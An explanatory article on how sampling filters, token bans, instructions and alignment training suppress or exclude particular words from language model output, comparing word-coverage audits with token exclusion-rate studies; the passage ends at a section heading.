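# Measuring Suppressed Words in Language Model Sampling: Yes-or-No Tests and Graded Probabilities

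## How a word becomes unavailable or unlikely

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each position, the model gives every token a probability. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. A word may be missing because the model gives it too little probability to appear often, or because the decoder excludes it before picking.

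The target word is the word whose availability someone wants to measure. Hard exclusion means the target word has probability exactly zero under the decoding settings in use, so no number of attempts will produce it. Soft suppression means the target word's probability is above zero but lower than under a stated reference, such as the same model without a certain instruction in its prompt. Some researchers, including Awad, Conde and colleagues in *Lost in Sampling* (2026), measure such losses because they fear that ordinary vocabulary is disappearing from machine-written text. Others measure them to check whether content they tried to remove from a model is really gone.

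### From raw scores to a choice

The model's last step produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, lay out the arithmetic: the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and multiplies that list by a matrix with one row per token, which yields one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If u(x) is the score of token x and T is a number called the temperature, then

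p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution: the probabilities of all tokens at one position, which add up to 1.

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which favours likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowered the model's probability for "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and raised its probability for "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, because it divides every score by the same positive number.

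The exponential function is always positive, so softmax alone gives every token a probability above zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that even wildly unsuitable continuations therefore receive some probability. Unless a computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero, an exact zero must come from another step that overrides the scores or discards tokens.

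The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one and so gives one fixed output per prompt. Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, produced bland text and repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into incoherence. They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get drawn too often.

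### Cutting off the tail

Truncation is the usual remedy. It sets the probability of some tokens to zero before sampling, and the tokens that remain available at that position form the kept set, written A below. The kept tokens' probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the decoder divides each of them by their sum, a step called renormalisation:

p′(x) = p(x)/Z if x is in A, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise, where Z is the sum of p(y) over all y in A.

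*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) uses this formula for the whole family of methods, which differ only in how they choose A.

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens:

A = the k tokens with the highest p(x).

*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used top-k sampling with k = 10, because fully random sampling could produce very unlikely words and the model had never learned to continue after such mistakes.

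Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps a fixed share of the probability:

A = the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus (top-p) sampling because top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, k, which is too small where hundreds of words would fit and too large where only one or two would.

Min-p sampling ties the cut-off to the leading token. With m for the chosen fraction and p(top) for the highest probability at the position,

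A = all x with p(x) ≥ m · p(top).

Nguyen and colleagues introduced it to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and they recommend values of m between 0.05 and 0.1.

Epsilon sampling sets a plain probability floor:

A = all x with p(x) > ε.

Hewitt and colleagues derived it from the principle that a decoder should never discard a word with substantial probability, however probable the other words are.

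Eta sampling lowers that floor where the distribution is very spread out:

A = all x with p(x) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h)).

Here h is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The same three authors added this rule because a flat floor removes too many words after an opening such as "The", where thousands could follow. They suggest thinking of ε as about 0.0009. At that value, the entropy term lowers the floor only when the distribution is more spread out than an even split over about 33 tokens.

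### One word under eight settings

Suppose that at temperature 1, the four most likely tokens at some position have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06. The target word is a single token with probability 0.04, and the remaining thirty tokens have probability 0.001 each. Starting from the most likely token, the cumulative probabilities are 0.50, 0.75, 0.87, 0.93 and, with the target, 0.97.

| Rule and setting | Cut-off at this position | Tokens in the kept set | Target word |
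|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | fifth rank | 5 | stays |
| Top-k, k = 4 | fourth rank | 4 | drops out |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | running total reaches 0.95 at the fifth token | 5 | stays |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | running total reaches 0.9 at the fourth token | 4 | drops out |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 | 5 | stays |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 4 | drops out |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 35 | stays |
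| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0.0009 (the entropy term gives 0.007) | 35 | stays |

Before filtering, the model gives the target a probability of 0.04 in every row. Only the filter changes, and in three of the eight rows it makes the word impossible. When four tokens remain, their probabilities sum to Z = 0.93, so renormalisation raises the leading token from 0.50 to 0.50/0.93, or about 0.54. This redistributes the probability of the target and the thirty tail tokens among the four that remain.

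The filter is meant to keep tail tokens out of the text, so removing a word is not necessarily an error. Without truncation, about 3 draws in 100 at such a position would land in the tail, and a text with 200 similar positions would contain about six tail tokens. But a rule based only on probabilities cannot distinguish a rare but fitting word from noise. Hewitt and colleagues make this objection to top-p in particular, since it can discard any token whose probability is below 1 − p. For a document that begins with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removed every other word in the vocabulary, including reasonable surnames. At that position the setting amounts to greedy decoding, which Finlayson and colleagues describe as the extreme case of truncation, in which only one token is kept.

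If the distribution is flat enough, a probability floor excludes every token. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, handle this by taking the most probable token whenever fewer than two remain. They describe top-k, top-p, min-p and epsilon sampling as widely used, so the choice among them matters in practice.

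Developers also combine several filters and apply them after the temperature. Awad and colleagues collected the settings that developers publish for some open models, whose weights anyone can download. Gemma-4-E4B comes with T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 and k = 64, which would keep the target word of the example. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct comes with T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and k = 20. At T = 0.7, the leading token of the example rises from 0.50 to about 0.63, while the second falls from 0.25 to about 0.23. Together they hold about 0.87, which exceeds 0.8, so only those two are kept. The published settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, also leave just two. A user who keeps the published settings would therefore have the word available with Gemma but not with the other two models, even if all three had produced identical raw scores.

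### Five causes and where they act

Truncation acts after the model has finished its computation. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the documentation for a widely used code library, lists the unprocessed scores ("logits") and the processed ones ("scores") as separate outputs. Anyone who runs an open model can compare the two to see whether the filter removed a word.

A hard token ban acts at the same stage, but on tokens that someone has named in advance. The software lowers the raw score of a listed token before the softmax. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the filter for forbidden words sets a banned token's score to minus infinity, and since exp(−∞) = 0, the token's probability becomes exactly zero. OpenAI offers a logit bias setting from −100 to 100, and according to its help page, −100 will block a token "in most cases". If a bias of −100 is added to the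 raw score at T = 1, it multiplies the token's odds by exp(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is not zero but is too small to distinguish from zero in practice.

Because tokens don't match words exactly, banning a token can leave the intended word available or block other words too. In OpenAI's example, "time" with a space before it and "time" without one are different tokens, so banning one leaves the other available. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would then also block every other word that starts with that token.

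An instruction in the prompt changes the scores that the model computes by changing its input, while the weights and the decoder stay the same. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each of 2,500 prompts not to use the word that was the natural reply. The instruction, which itself contained the word, usually lowered the word's probability. But it raised the probability in 13% of the prompts where the model's most probable answer avoided the word, and in 27% of those where the word appeared anyway.

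Alignment training further adjusts the weights of a base model, which is a raw text predictor, to produce an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. One common explanation for its effect on vocabulary is that human raters favour familiar-sounding responses, so training shifts probability towards familiar words. Awad and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions on 100 moderately rare words, each in ten passages from old books. Averaged over matched settings, the share of words that passed the filter in at least one passage was 0.740 for the base models and 0.728 for the aligned versions. The drop was small, and the aligned version of Gemma-3-12B kept more words than its base model. The comparison also detects only changes that move a word across the cut-off, so it would miss a fall in a word's probability from 0.04 to 0.03 if the word stayed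 in the kept set.

Unlearning also changes a trained model's weights, with the aim of stopping it from producing specified content. Paech and colleagues built a similar training method to reduce clichés, such as the name "Elara", which the model Gemma-3-12B used in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Their method stops a story at the point where the unwanted word would begin, then raises the scores of several alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya") relative to the score of the unwanted token. A penalty keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their old values. The unwanted patterns became 83 to 92% less frequent in that model, depending on the length of the list of patterns. They did not disappear, which is expected because finite changes to the weights produce finite scores, and the softmax gives every token with a finite score some probability.

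Truncation and outright bans produce hard exclusion, while instructions and training produce soft suppression unless something else intervenes. In practice, the decoder's filter usually does, because it is applied afterwards. Suppose training takes 0.03 away from the target word of the example and gives it to the leading token. The probabilities are now 0.53, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01, plus the same tail. The four leading tokens add up to 0.96, so top-p at 0.95, which previously kept the target, now excludes it. Training only made the word less likely, but it can't be sampled under these settings unless top-p is raised, for example to 0.99.

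## Testing whether a word survives the sampling filter

To test whether a filter removes a word, a researcher needs a passage where the word would be a sensible choice, and human writing supplies such passages. If a writer used "crimson" after a certain passage, a researcher can give a model the same passage and check whether the filter keeps "crimson" as a possible next word. Awad and colleagues (2026) tested 100 moderately rare words this way and found that under ordinary settings the filter excluded the writer's word in more than three quarters of the passages. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, tested all the tokens of more than 5,000 human texts and found that common settings excluded 8 to 18% of them.

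### The forced-path audit

Awad and colleagues use a forced-path audit, in which software feeds a model a human-written text and records the rank and probability the model assigns to each token. The model never chooses a word itself.

The researchers drew their 100 target words at random from ranks 10,000 to 40,000 of a web word-frequency list. They left out more common words because they expected these to pass the filter, and rarer words because they thought models might have seen too few examples of them. A check against dictionary word lists removed web addresses and scanning errors. The final list runs from "offenders" (rank 10,104) to "precipitated" (rank 39,823) and includes "crimson", "tyranny", "jug" and "morphine".

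The researchers then collected ten passages for each word from PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919. For each passage, a program jumped to a random point in the collection, searched forward to the next occurrence of the word and took the 256 tokens before it. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check whether each passage was coherent, and replaced the ones that failed, such as fragments of an index. This gave 1,000 word-passage pairs.

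In the audit itself, the model reads the passage and produces its next-token distribution. The software looks up the first token of the target word, notes its rank and probability, and appends that token to the passage however improbable it was. It then repeats the step for the word's next token until the word is complete. If the word w has tokens t₁ to tₙ, c is the passage and Aᵢ is the kept set at the i-th step, then

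R(w, c) = 1 if tᵢ is in Aᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and R(w, c) = 0 otherwise.

A word with R = 1 is reachable in that passage. The kept set at each step contains the tokens that top-k, top-p or min-p would leave.

Suppose a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits "sylvan" into "syl" and "van". At the first step, "syl" has rank 30 and probability 0.004, the leading token has probability 0.20, and the 29 tokens ahead of "syl" have a combined probability of 0.86. After "syl", "van" has rank 1 and probability 0.9.

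| Rule and setting | "syl" | "van" | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | stays | stays | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | drops out | stays | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | stays | stays | 1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | drops out | stays | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.01 | stays | stays | 1 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | drops out | stays | 0 |

In this example, the first piece determines the result in every row. The filter compares only the probabilities at the current position, so it doesn't take into account that "syl" would lead to a good word.

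### The Word Coverage Score

The Word Coverage Score (WCS) is the share of word and passage pairs in which the target word is reachable. For a filter setting θ and a total of N pairs,

WCS(θ) = (1/N) Σ R(w, c),

where the sum runs over all pairs. A single word has its own score, which averages over that word's set of passages C(w):

WCS(θ, w) = (1/|C(w)|) Σ R(w, c).

A word that is reachable in three of its ten passages scores 0.3. A word that scores 0 counts as "erased".

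Awad and colleagues audited seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its aligned version, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For six models, they report results at the developers' documented settings or at the nearest temperature they tested. In the table, "it" marks the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-E4B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further to imitate a larger reasoning model.

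| Model | Setting | Words erased | WCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | p = 0.9, T = 0.7 | 31% | 0.230 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 22% | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | p = 0.95, T = 0.7 | 37% | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 43% | 0.144 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 48% | 0.124 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 57% | 0.059 |

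Even the best model could have produced the author's word in only 230 of the 1,000 passages. The Llama and DeepSeek rows may slightly overstate how often the word survives, because both models have a recommended temperature of 0.6, and a lower temperature can shrink the set of words top-p keeps but never enlarge it.

The two scores rank the models differently. Gemma-4-E4B loses the fewest words entirely, but Llama keeps its reachable words available in more passages, an average of about 3.3 per word compared with 2.2 for Gemma. Gemma is therefore preferable if a word only needs to be able to appear somewhere, and Llama if it should be available wherever it fits.

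"Erased" is a strong label for a result from ten passages. IPTC's *How Sampling Limits LLM Vocabulary* (2026), a notice about this preprint from its authors' research centre in Madrid, goes further and says the settings prevent many suitable words "from ever being generated". That claim is too strong. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, 5.9% of pairs survive. If those survivors were scattered over the words at random, about 54% of words (0.941¹⁰) would have none among their ten passages, and the audit found 57%. With thirty passages per word, random scatter would leave only about 16% of words with none, so most of the words that this model "erased" would probably turn out to be reachable in a larger sample. For Llama, random scatter would predict 7% of words erased, but the audit found 31%, so some words really are much harder for it to reach than others.

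Other tests varied one filter at a time. At T = 0.7, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removed a substantial share of the words in most models, and many were still missing at p = 0.99. Top-k and min-p kept more words in most models. Even at a temperature of 1.5, which few people would use for ordinary writing, the word was still unreachable in a large share of passages.

### Base models against aligned ones

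The most striking comparison in the audit is between the two Gemma-4-E4B rows. Both versions were tested with the same tokenizer, settings and passages, but the WCS falls from 0.173 for the base model to 0.059 for the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning therefore removed about two thirds of the pairs that the base model could reach. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which seems right, but some of it may come from the input format. As they describe the audit, the software supplies only the book passage, whereas people normally put questions to an instruction-tuned model in a chat format. If that mismatch explains part of the fall, the fall would be smaller in normal use.

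Across all matched model pairs and settings, the average WCS falls only from 0.290 for base models to 0.277 for aligned ones, or 13 pairs in 1,000. The researchers call this drop small but consistent, and they take the wider pattern as strong evidence that preference training narrows the usable vocabulary in most cases. The average alone is not enough to support that conclusion. If the Gemma-4 gap of 0.114 held at every setting, it would lower an average over seven pairs by about 0.016, which is more than the whole observed drop. The other pairs partly cancel out. The aligned version of Gemma-3-12B scored higher than its base model, the Qwen and Llama versions scored close to theirs, and the DeepSeek model scored well below the Qwen model it was built on. The effect of alignment on rare words seems to depend heavily on how a particular developer did it.

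### Which words are hard to reach

Rarity explains little of the difference between words inside this frequency band. Averaged over all models, passages and settings, "supposedly" (rank 14,095) was reachable 7.6% of the time and "bridle" (rank 37,428) 43.4%. The correlation between a word's score and its log frequency was 0.29, so frequency accounts for about 8% of the variation.

Part of speech may matter more. Nine of the ten easiest words that Awad and colleagues list are nouns, such as "bedside", "horns" and "strangers". The ten hardest include the adverbs "supposedly", "exceptionally" and "doubtless" and the adjectives "sylvan" and "dubious". Only one of the ten, "dishonesty", is always a noun. This may be because the subject of a passage makes certain nouns likely, whereas a writer can almost always leave out an adverb or pick another. Twenty words are too few to settle this, but a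 much larger count from the other research group shows the same ordering.

### The exclusion rate

Testing every token of a text, instead of chosen words, began as a way to check whether a top-p filter that keeps 90% of the probability also keeps the token the human wrote 90% of the time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) checked this with OPT, an older family of open models, at 245,923 positions in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. At p = 0.9, the kept set contained the human's token less than 90% of the time. The shortfall was largest where the model was most certain, and it grew moderately with model size.

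As with "Donald" and "Trump", top-p excludes other words here because the model is nearly certain of one. In another example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p at 0.9 would exclude a writer's "was".

Garcés Arias and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general measure, because they wanted to know why software can still tell machine text from human text. Their exclusion rate is the share of tokens in human text that fall outside the kept set. For a text of N tokens,

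exclusion rate = (1/N) Σ e(t),

where e(t) is 1 if the token at position t is outside the kept set and 0 if it is inside. They computed it for fiction, news reports and Wikipedia articles, and averaged the results over five open models, from GPT2-XL (2019) to Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 49.5% | 47.8% | 51.3% | 49.5% |
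| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 15.0% | 16.1% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The first row amounts to greedy decoding. The human's token was the model's most probable token about half of the time and among the top five about three quarters of the time. But 4 to 7% of human tokens ranked below 100th, which raised the mean rank to between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text, while the median stayed between 1 and 2. Most of a text is easy to predict, and the filter's losses come from a small number of surprising choices.

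News loses the least under top-k and the most under top-p, probably because models predict news more confidently. Top-k keeps ten or fifty tokens regardless of the model's confidence, while top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident.

At p = 0.9, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the filter excluded less than 10% of words on average, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues found that it excluded more than 10%. Newer models and differences in context may each explain part of the gap. Ravfogel and colleagues gave their models single sentences, in which the early words have almost nothing before them, while Garcés Arias and colleagues supplied a prompt first. In the newer measurements, the exclusion rate stays close to the probability that the filter removed.

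Two of the three text collections were probably in the models' training data, which would make the human's word choices look more predictable than they are. As a check, the researchers tested a news passage about events in January 2026, after all the models had finished training. At k = 10, GPT2-XL would have excluded 24.6% of the passage's tokens, and Qwen2-7B would have excluded 14.8%, close to the news average of 15.7%. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one passage.

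### Content words and function words

An average over all tokens mixes words such as "the" and "of" with words that carry the meaning. Garcés Arias and colleagues separated the two with software that labels parts of speech, using 600 passages and three sizes of GPT-2. At k = 10, the filter excluded 42.4% of content-word tokens (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numerals) and 12.0% of function-word tokens (such as articles, prepositions and pronouns). Even at k = 50, it excluded 24.4% of content-word tokens, but only 2.7% of function-word tokens.

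Adverbs had the highest exclusion rate at k = 10, at 54.5%, followed by verbs at 52.5% and adjectives at 52.2%. The rate for nouns was 35.2%. The easiest and hardest words in the WCS audit suggested the same ordering, and here it is based on several hundred thousand observations.

These exclusion rates were measured on GPT-2 and probably overstate the loss in newer models. In news text, content-word exclusion fell from 40.5% in the smallest of the three models to 32.5% in the largest. The ratio of content-word to function-word exclusion varied less, staying between 3.3 and 3.8 in every combination of model and text type. The ratio doesn't establish whether being a content word matters in itself, because content words are also rarer on average and the researchers did not control for the frequency of individual words.

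### What a probability floor changes

In a separate run, Garcés Arias and colleagues also compared the two floor rules, epsilon and eta sampling, with the usual filters. The top-p and top-k baselines in that run differed slightly from those above.

| Rule and setting | Human tokens excluded | Average size of kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
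| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 6.8% | 66 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |

Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 excludes fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.95 and keeps fewer than half as many candidates on average. In each of the five models, both floor rules had a setting that excluded 23 to 38% fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping a smaller set of candidates. The researchers attribute this to positions where many words would fit, because a floor lets the kept set widen there. The gain may also come from positions like the "My name" case, where one token dominates. Top-p stops after that token, while a floor still admits any alternative above the threshold.

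Under every probability floor tested, at least 4.2% of human tokens could not be sampled. Some exclusion is unavoidable in principle. Finlayson and colleagues proved that a probability threshold can guarantee every sampled token a nonzero chance of being right, but any such threshold also discards some tokens that could have been right.

Neither measure penalizes a filter for letting in bad tokens. A decoder with no filter would have a WCS of 1 and an exclusion rate of 0, but it would produce the incoherent text that filters are meant to prevent. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not ask people to rate text generated with the floor rules, though they cite earlier human evaluations by Hewitt and colleagues that favoured eta sampling.

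Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, had already proposed a test that counts both kinds of error. They arranged the sentences of about 6.5 million Wikipedia articles into a tree, so that for a given sentence opening they could look up every word that some writer had used next. Counting down from the model's most probable token, they find the smallest kept set that contains all of those words, written A*. A filter that keeps the set A then scores

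recall = min(|A|/|A*|, 1) and risk = max(|A|/|A*| − 1, 0),

where the bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. If A* has 40 tokens, top-k with k = 20 has a recall of 0.5 and no risk, while k = 50 has full recall and a risk of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues then tune each filter to the same average risk and compare recall. This prevents a filter from winning just by keeping everything. The price is that A* contains only what Wikipedia's writers happened to use. A fitting word that none of them chose can count as a risk, so the researchers restricted the test to 593 openings with many recorded continuations.

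### Why one audit finds 80% and the other 8%

At documented settings, the WCS audit implies that the filter excludes the author's word in 77 to 94% of passages. The exclusion rate, which is the share of tokens the filter excludes, is 8 to 18% at common settings. Both can describe the same text. For example, if a 20-token sentence contains "sylvan", split as before, and the filter excludes only "syl", the exclusion rate is 1/20, or 5%, while the WCS for that word and passage is 0.

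Most of the gap arises because Awad and colleagues look only at positions where a writer used a moderately rare word, while the exclusion rate also counts commas, articles and the predictable endings of long words.

Four of the six rows in the WCS table use T = 0.7, which widens the gap because top-p stops sooner than it would at T = 1, the temperature used for the exclusion rates. But temperature can't be the main cause. The base version of Gemma-4-E4B ran at T = 1.0 with top-p at 0.95 and k = 64, and the filter still excluded the target word in 83% of passages. In the other study, top-p at 0.95 excluded 3.9% of tokens and k = 50 excluded 8.1%. Together they would exclude at most about 12%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but temperature can't explain this roughly sevenfold difference.

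A word survives only if all its tokens do, so more words are filtered out. If each token of a three-token word had an independent 82% chance of surviving, the average rate at k = 10, the whole word would survive only 55% of the time. The actual loss is usually smaller because the first token of a word often makes the rest easy to predict.

The choice of text probably matters too. Books from before 1919 contain phrasing that appears less often in modern models' training data, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge a historical bias. The kind of text made only a modest difference among the three modern types, where the exclusion rate at k = 10 ranged from 15.7% to 20.4%. Neither group tested the same words in both old and modern prose, so it is unclear how much of the WCS result depends on the age of the books.

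### Tokenizers and other limits

Each model family has its own tokenizer, so the same word may be one token in one family and three in another. A word split into three tokens must pass the filter three times. Awad and colleagues therefore warn that their results for some words are not fully comparable across models. The difference between Llama at 0.230 and Qwen2.5 at 0.144 could come partly from how the two tokenizers split the 100 words, as well as from the models' different settings. The comparison between the two Gemma-4-E4B versions does not have this problem.

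Garcés Arias and colleagues compute every rate within one model's tokenizer and average only the resulting percentages. This avoids comparing ranks between vocabularies of different sizes, but splitting a word into several tokens still affects the rate, and the effect can be opposite to its effect on the WCS. If "sylvan" is a single token and the filter excludes it, the filter has excluded one token out of one. If the word is split into "syl" and "van" and only "syl" fails, the filter has excluded one out of two, so the exclusion rate is lower even though the word is just as unreachable. Zhou and colleagues avoid the issue by checking only the first piece. If the model's candidate is "sec" and the recorded word is "section", they count a success and skip the rest. That makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the filter would let the model finish the word.

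Neither study compares min-p with the floor rules, which also limits what anyone can conclude about the best filter. Awad and colleagues tested min-p but neither floor rule, while Garcés Arias and colleagues tested the floor rules but left min-p for later work. Both studies cover only English. Both also need the model's complete next-token distribution, which commercial services seldom provide, so they used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and did not test the largest current systems.

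The WCS audit also limits the model's context to the 256 tokens before the target word, perhaps a page of a novel. If "sylvan" appeared several times in earlier chapters, a model with those chapters in its input could give the word a much higher probability than the audit recorded.

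## What a yes-or-no test misses and overstates

A word can pass the sampling filter and still hardly ever appear. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their Word Coverage Score (WCS) counts only words that the filter makes impossible, not those that merely become rarer. They conclude that their results are a "conservative lower bound on the true scale of word erosion". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the real loss would then be at least the 77% of passages in which the filter excluded the writer's word. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a loss.

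### The lower-bound claim

The claim is easiest to defend if a loss means the missing share of a word's natural probability. Let q(c) be the probability that a human writer would use the word after passage c, and p′(c) the probability that the model uses it there once the filter has acted. The loss in that passage is

L(c) = max(1 − p′(c)/q(c), 0).

If the filter excludes the word, p′(c) is 0 and the loss is 1. If the word survives, the loss is between 0 and 1, but the WCS counts it as 0. The average loss is therefore at least 1 − WCS. For a WCS of 0.230, that is at least 0.77, and it would be 0.885 if the surviving words kept half their natural probability.

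The argument is valid, but the formula counts every gain as zero, so a passage where the model overuses the word can't offset one where the word is missing. It also gives every passage the same weight, whether the word was a likely choice there or a one-in-a-thousand one. To find out whether a word is becoming rarer in machine text, one would instead add up its probabilities over many passages, before and after filtering, and compare the totals. This comparison doesn't need q(c), an advantage because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues note, nobody can directly observe the probabilities behind a human writer's choices.

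Truncation cannot keep a word among the candidates and lower its probability, because dividing the kept words' probabilities by their sum can only raise them or leave them unchanged. Awad and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also attribute the milder kind of loss to the filter.

### Truncation raises the words it keeps

Renormalisation divides each kept word's probability by Z, the total probability of the kept words. Since Z is at most 1, no kept word's probability can fall. In the earlier example of a target word at 0.04, top-p at 0.95 gives Z = 0.97, so the target's probability rises to 0.04/0.97, or about 0.041.

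How much the remaining words' probabilities rise depends on the sampling rule. Top-p sampling keeps at least a share p of the probability, so it multiplies each remaining word's probability by at most 1/p, a rise of at most 5% at p = 0.95 and 25% at p = 0.8. Top-k sampling has no such limit. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that k = 10 kept 82% of the probability on average. At a position where it keeps that share, each remaining word's probability rises by 22%.

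A stricter filter doesn't lower the probabilities of the tokens it keeps either. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that almost all common rules keep the most probable tokens down to some cutoff, so for any two such rules at one position, one kept set contains the other. The stricter rule's distribution is therefore the looser rule's, restricted to fewer tokens and rescaled. They measure the distance between the two as 1 − Z(strict)/Z(loose), where Z is the total probability a rule keeps before rescaling. In the example, top-p at 0.9 keeps 0.93 of the probability and top-p at 0.95 keeps 0.97, so the distance is 1 − 0.93/0.97, or about 0.041. This is the target's probability under the looser setting, because the target is the only token that the looser setting keeps and the stricter one removes. The four tokens that both settings keep are slightly more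 probable under the stricter one.

Soft suppression must therefore come from another step, and temperature is the simplest candidate. A temperature of 0.7 cuts the target word's probability from 4% to about 1.7% before any filter acts.

| Setting (calculated for the invented example) | Target's probability | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no filter | 4.0% | yes |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 4.1% | yes |
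| T = 0.7, no filter | 1.7% | yes |
| T = 0.7, top-k 5 | 1.7% | yes |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 0 | no |

A yes-or-no test gives the same result in the first four rows, although the word is less than half as frequent in two of them. In the last row, the cumulative probability at the lower temperature reaches 0.95 before the target word is counted, so the word is excluded entirely instead of just becoming less likely.

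A small reduction in temperature lowers the probability of tokens whose probability is below exp(−h), where h is the entropy of the distribution, and raises the probability of the others. Here h is about 1.45 and exp(−h) is about 0.23, so all but the two most likely tokens become less likely. Rare words almost always become less likely.

Training is the other main source of suppression. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures its effect with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next token. Alignment training typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. With 1.2 effective choices, most of the words that were plausible under the base model have very little probability left. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot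 Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes a narrowing of outputs to alignment training.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for how this can happen. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, predicts people will prefer. A penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, the reference model. For a choice between two responses, the analysis gives

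p_rlhf(y) = p_ref(y) · p_reward(y) / S,

where S is the sum of the same product over both responses. Suppose the reference model gives the less common wording 10%, and the reward model puts the share of people who prefer it at 40%. The trained model then uses it with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.54), or about 6.9%. A minority preference of 40% has pushed an already uncommon wording further down, but the formula yields zero only if one of the factors was zero to begin with.

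Training doesn't always narrow a model's choices, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs more varied than the human data. In those cases, the surviving words may be more frequent than in human writing, and the extra loss that Awad and colleagues expect could be small or absent.

### Ten passages with a coverage of 0.3

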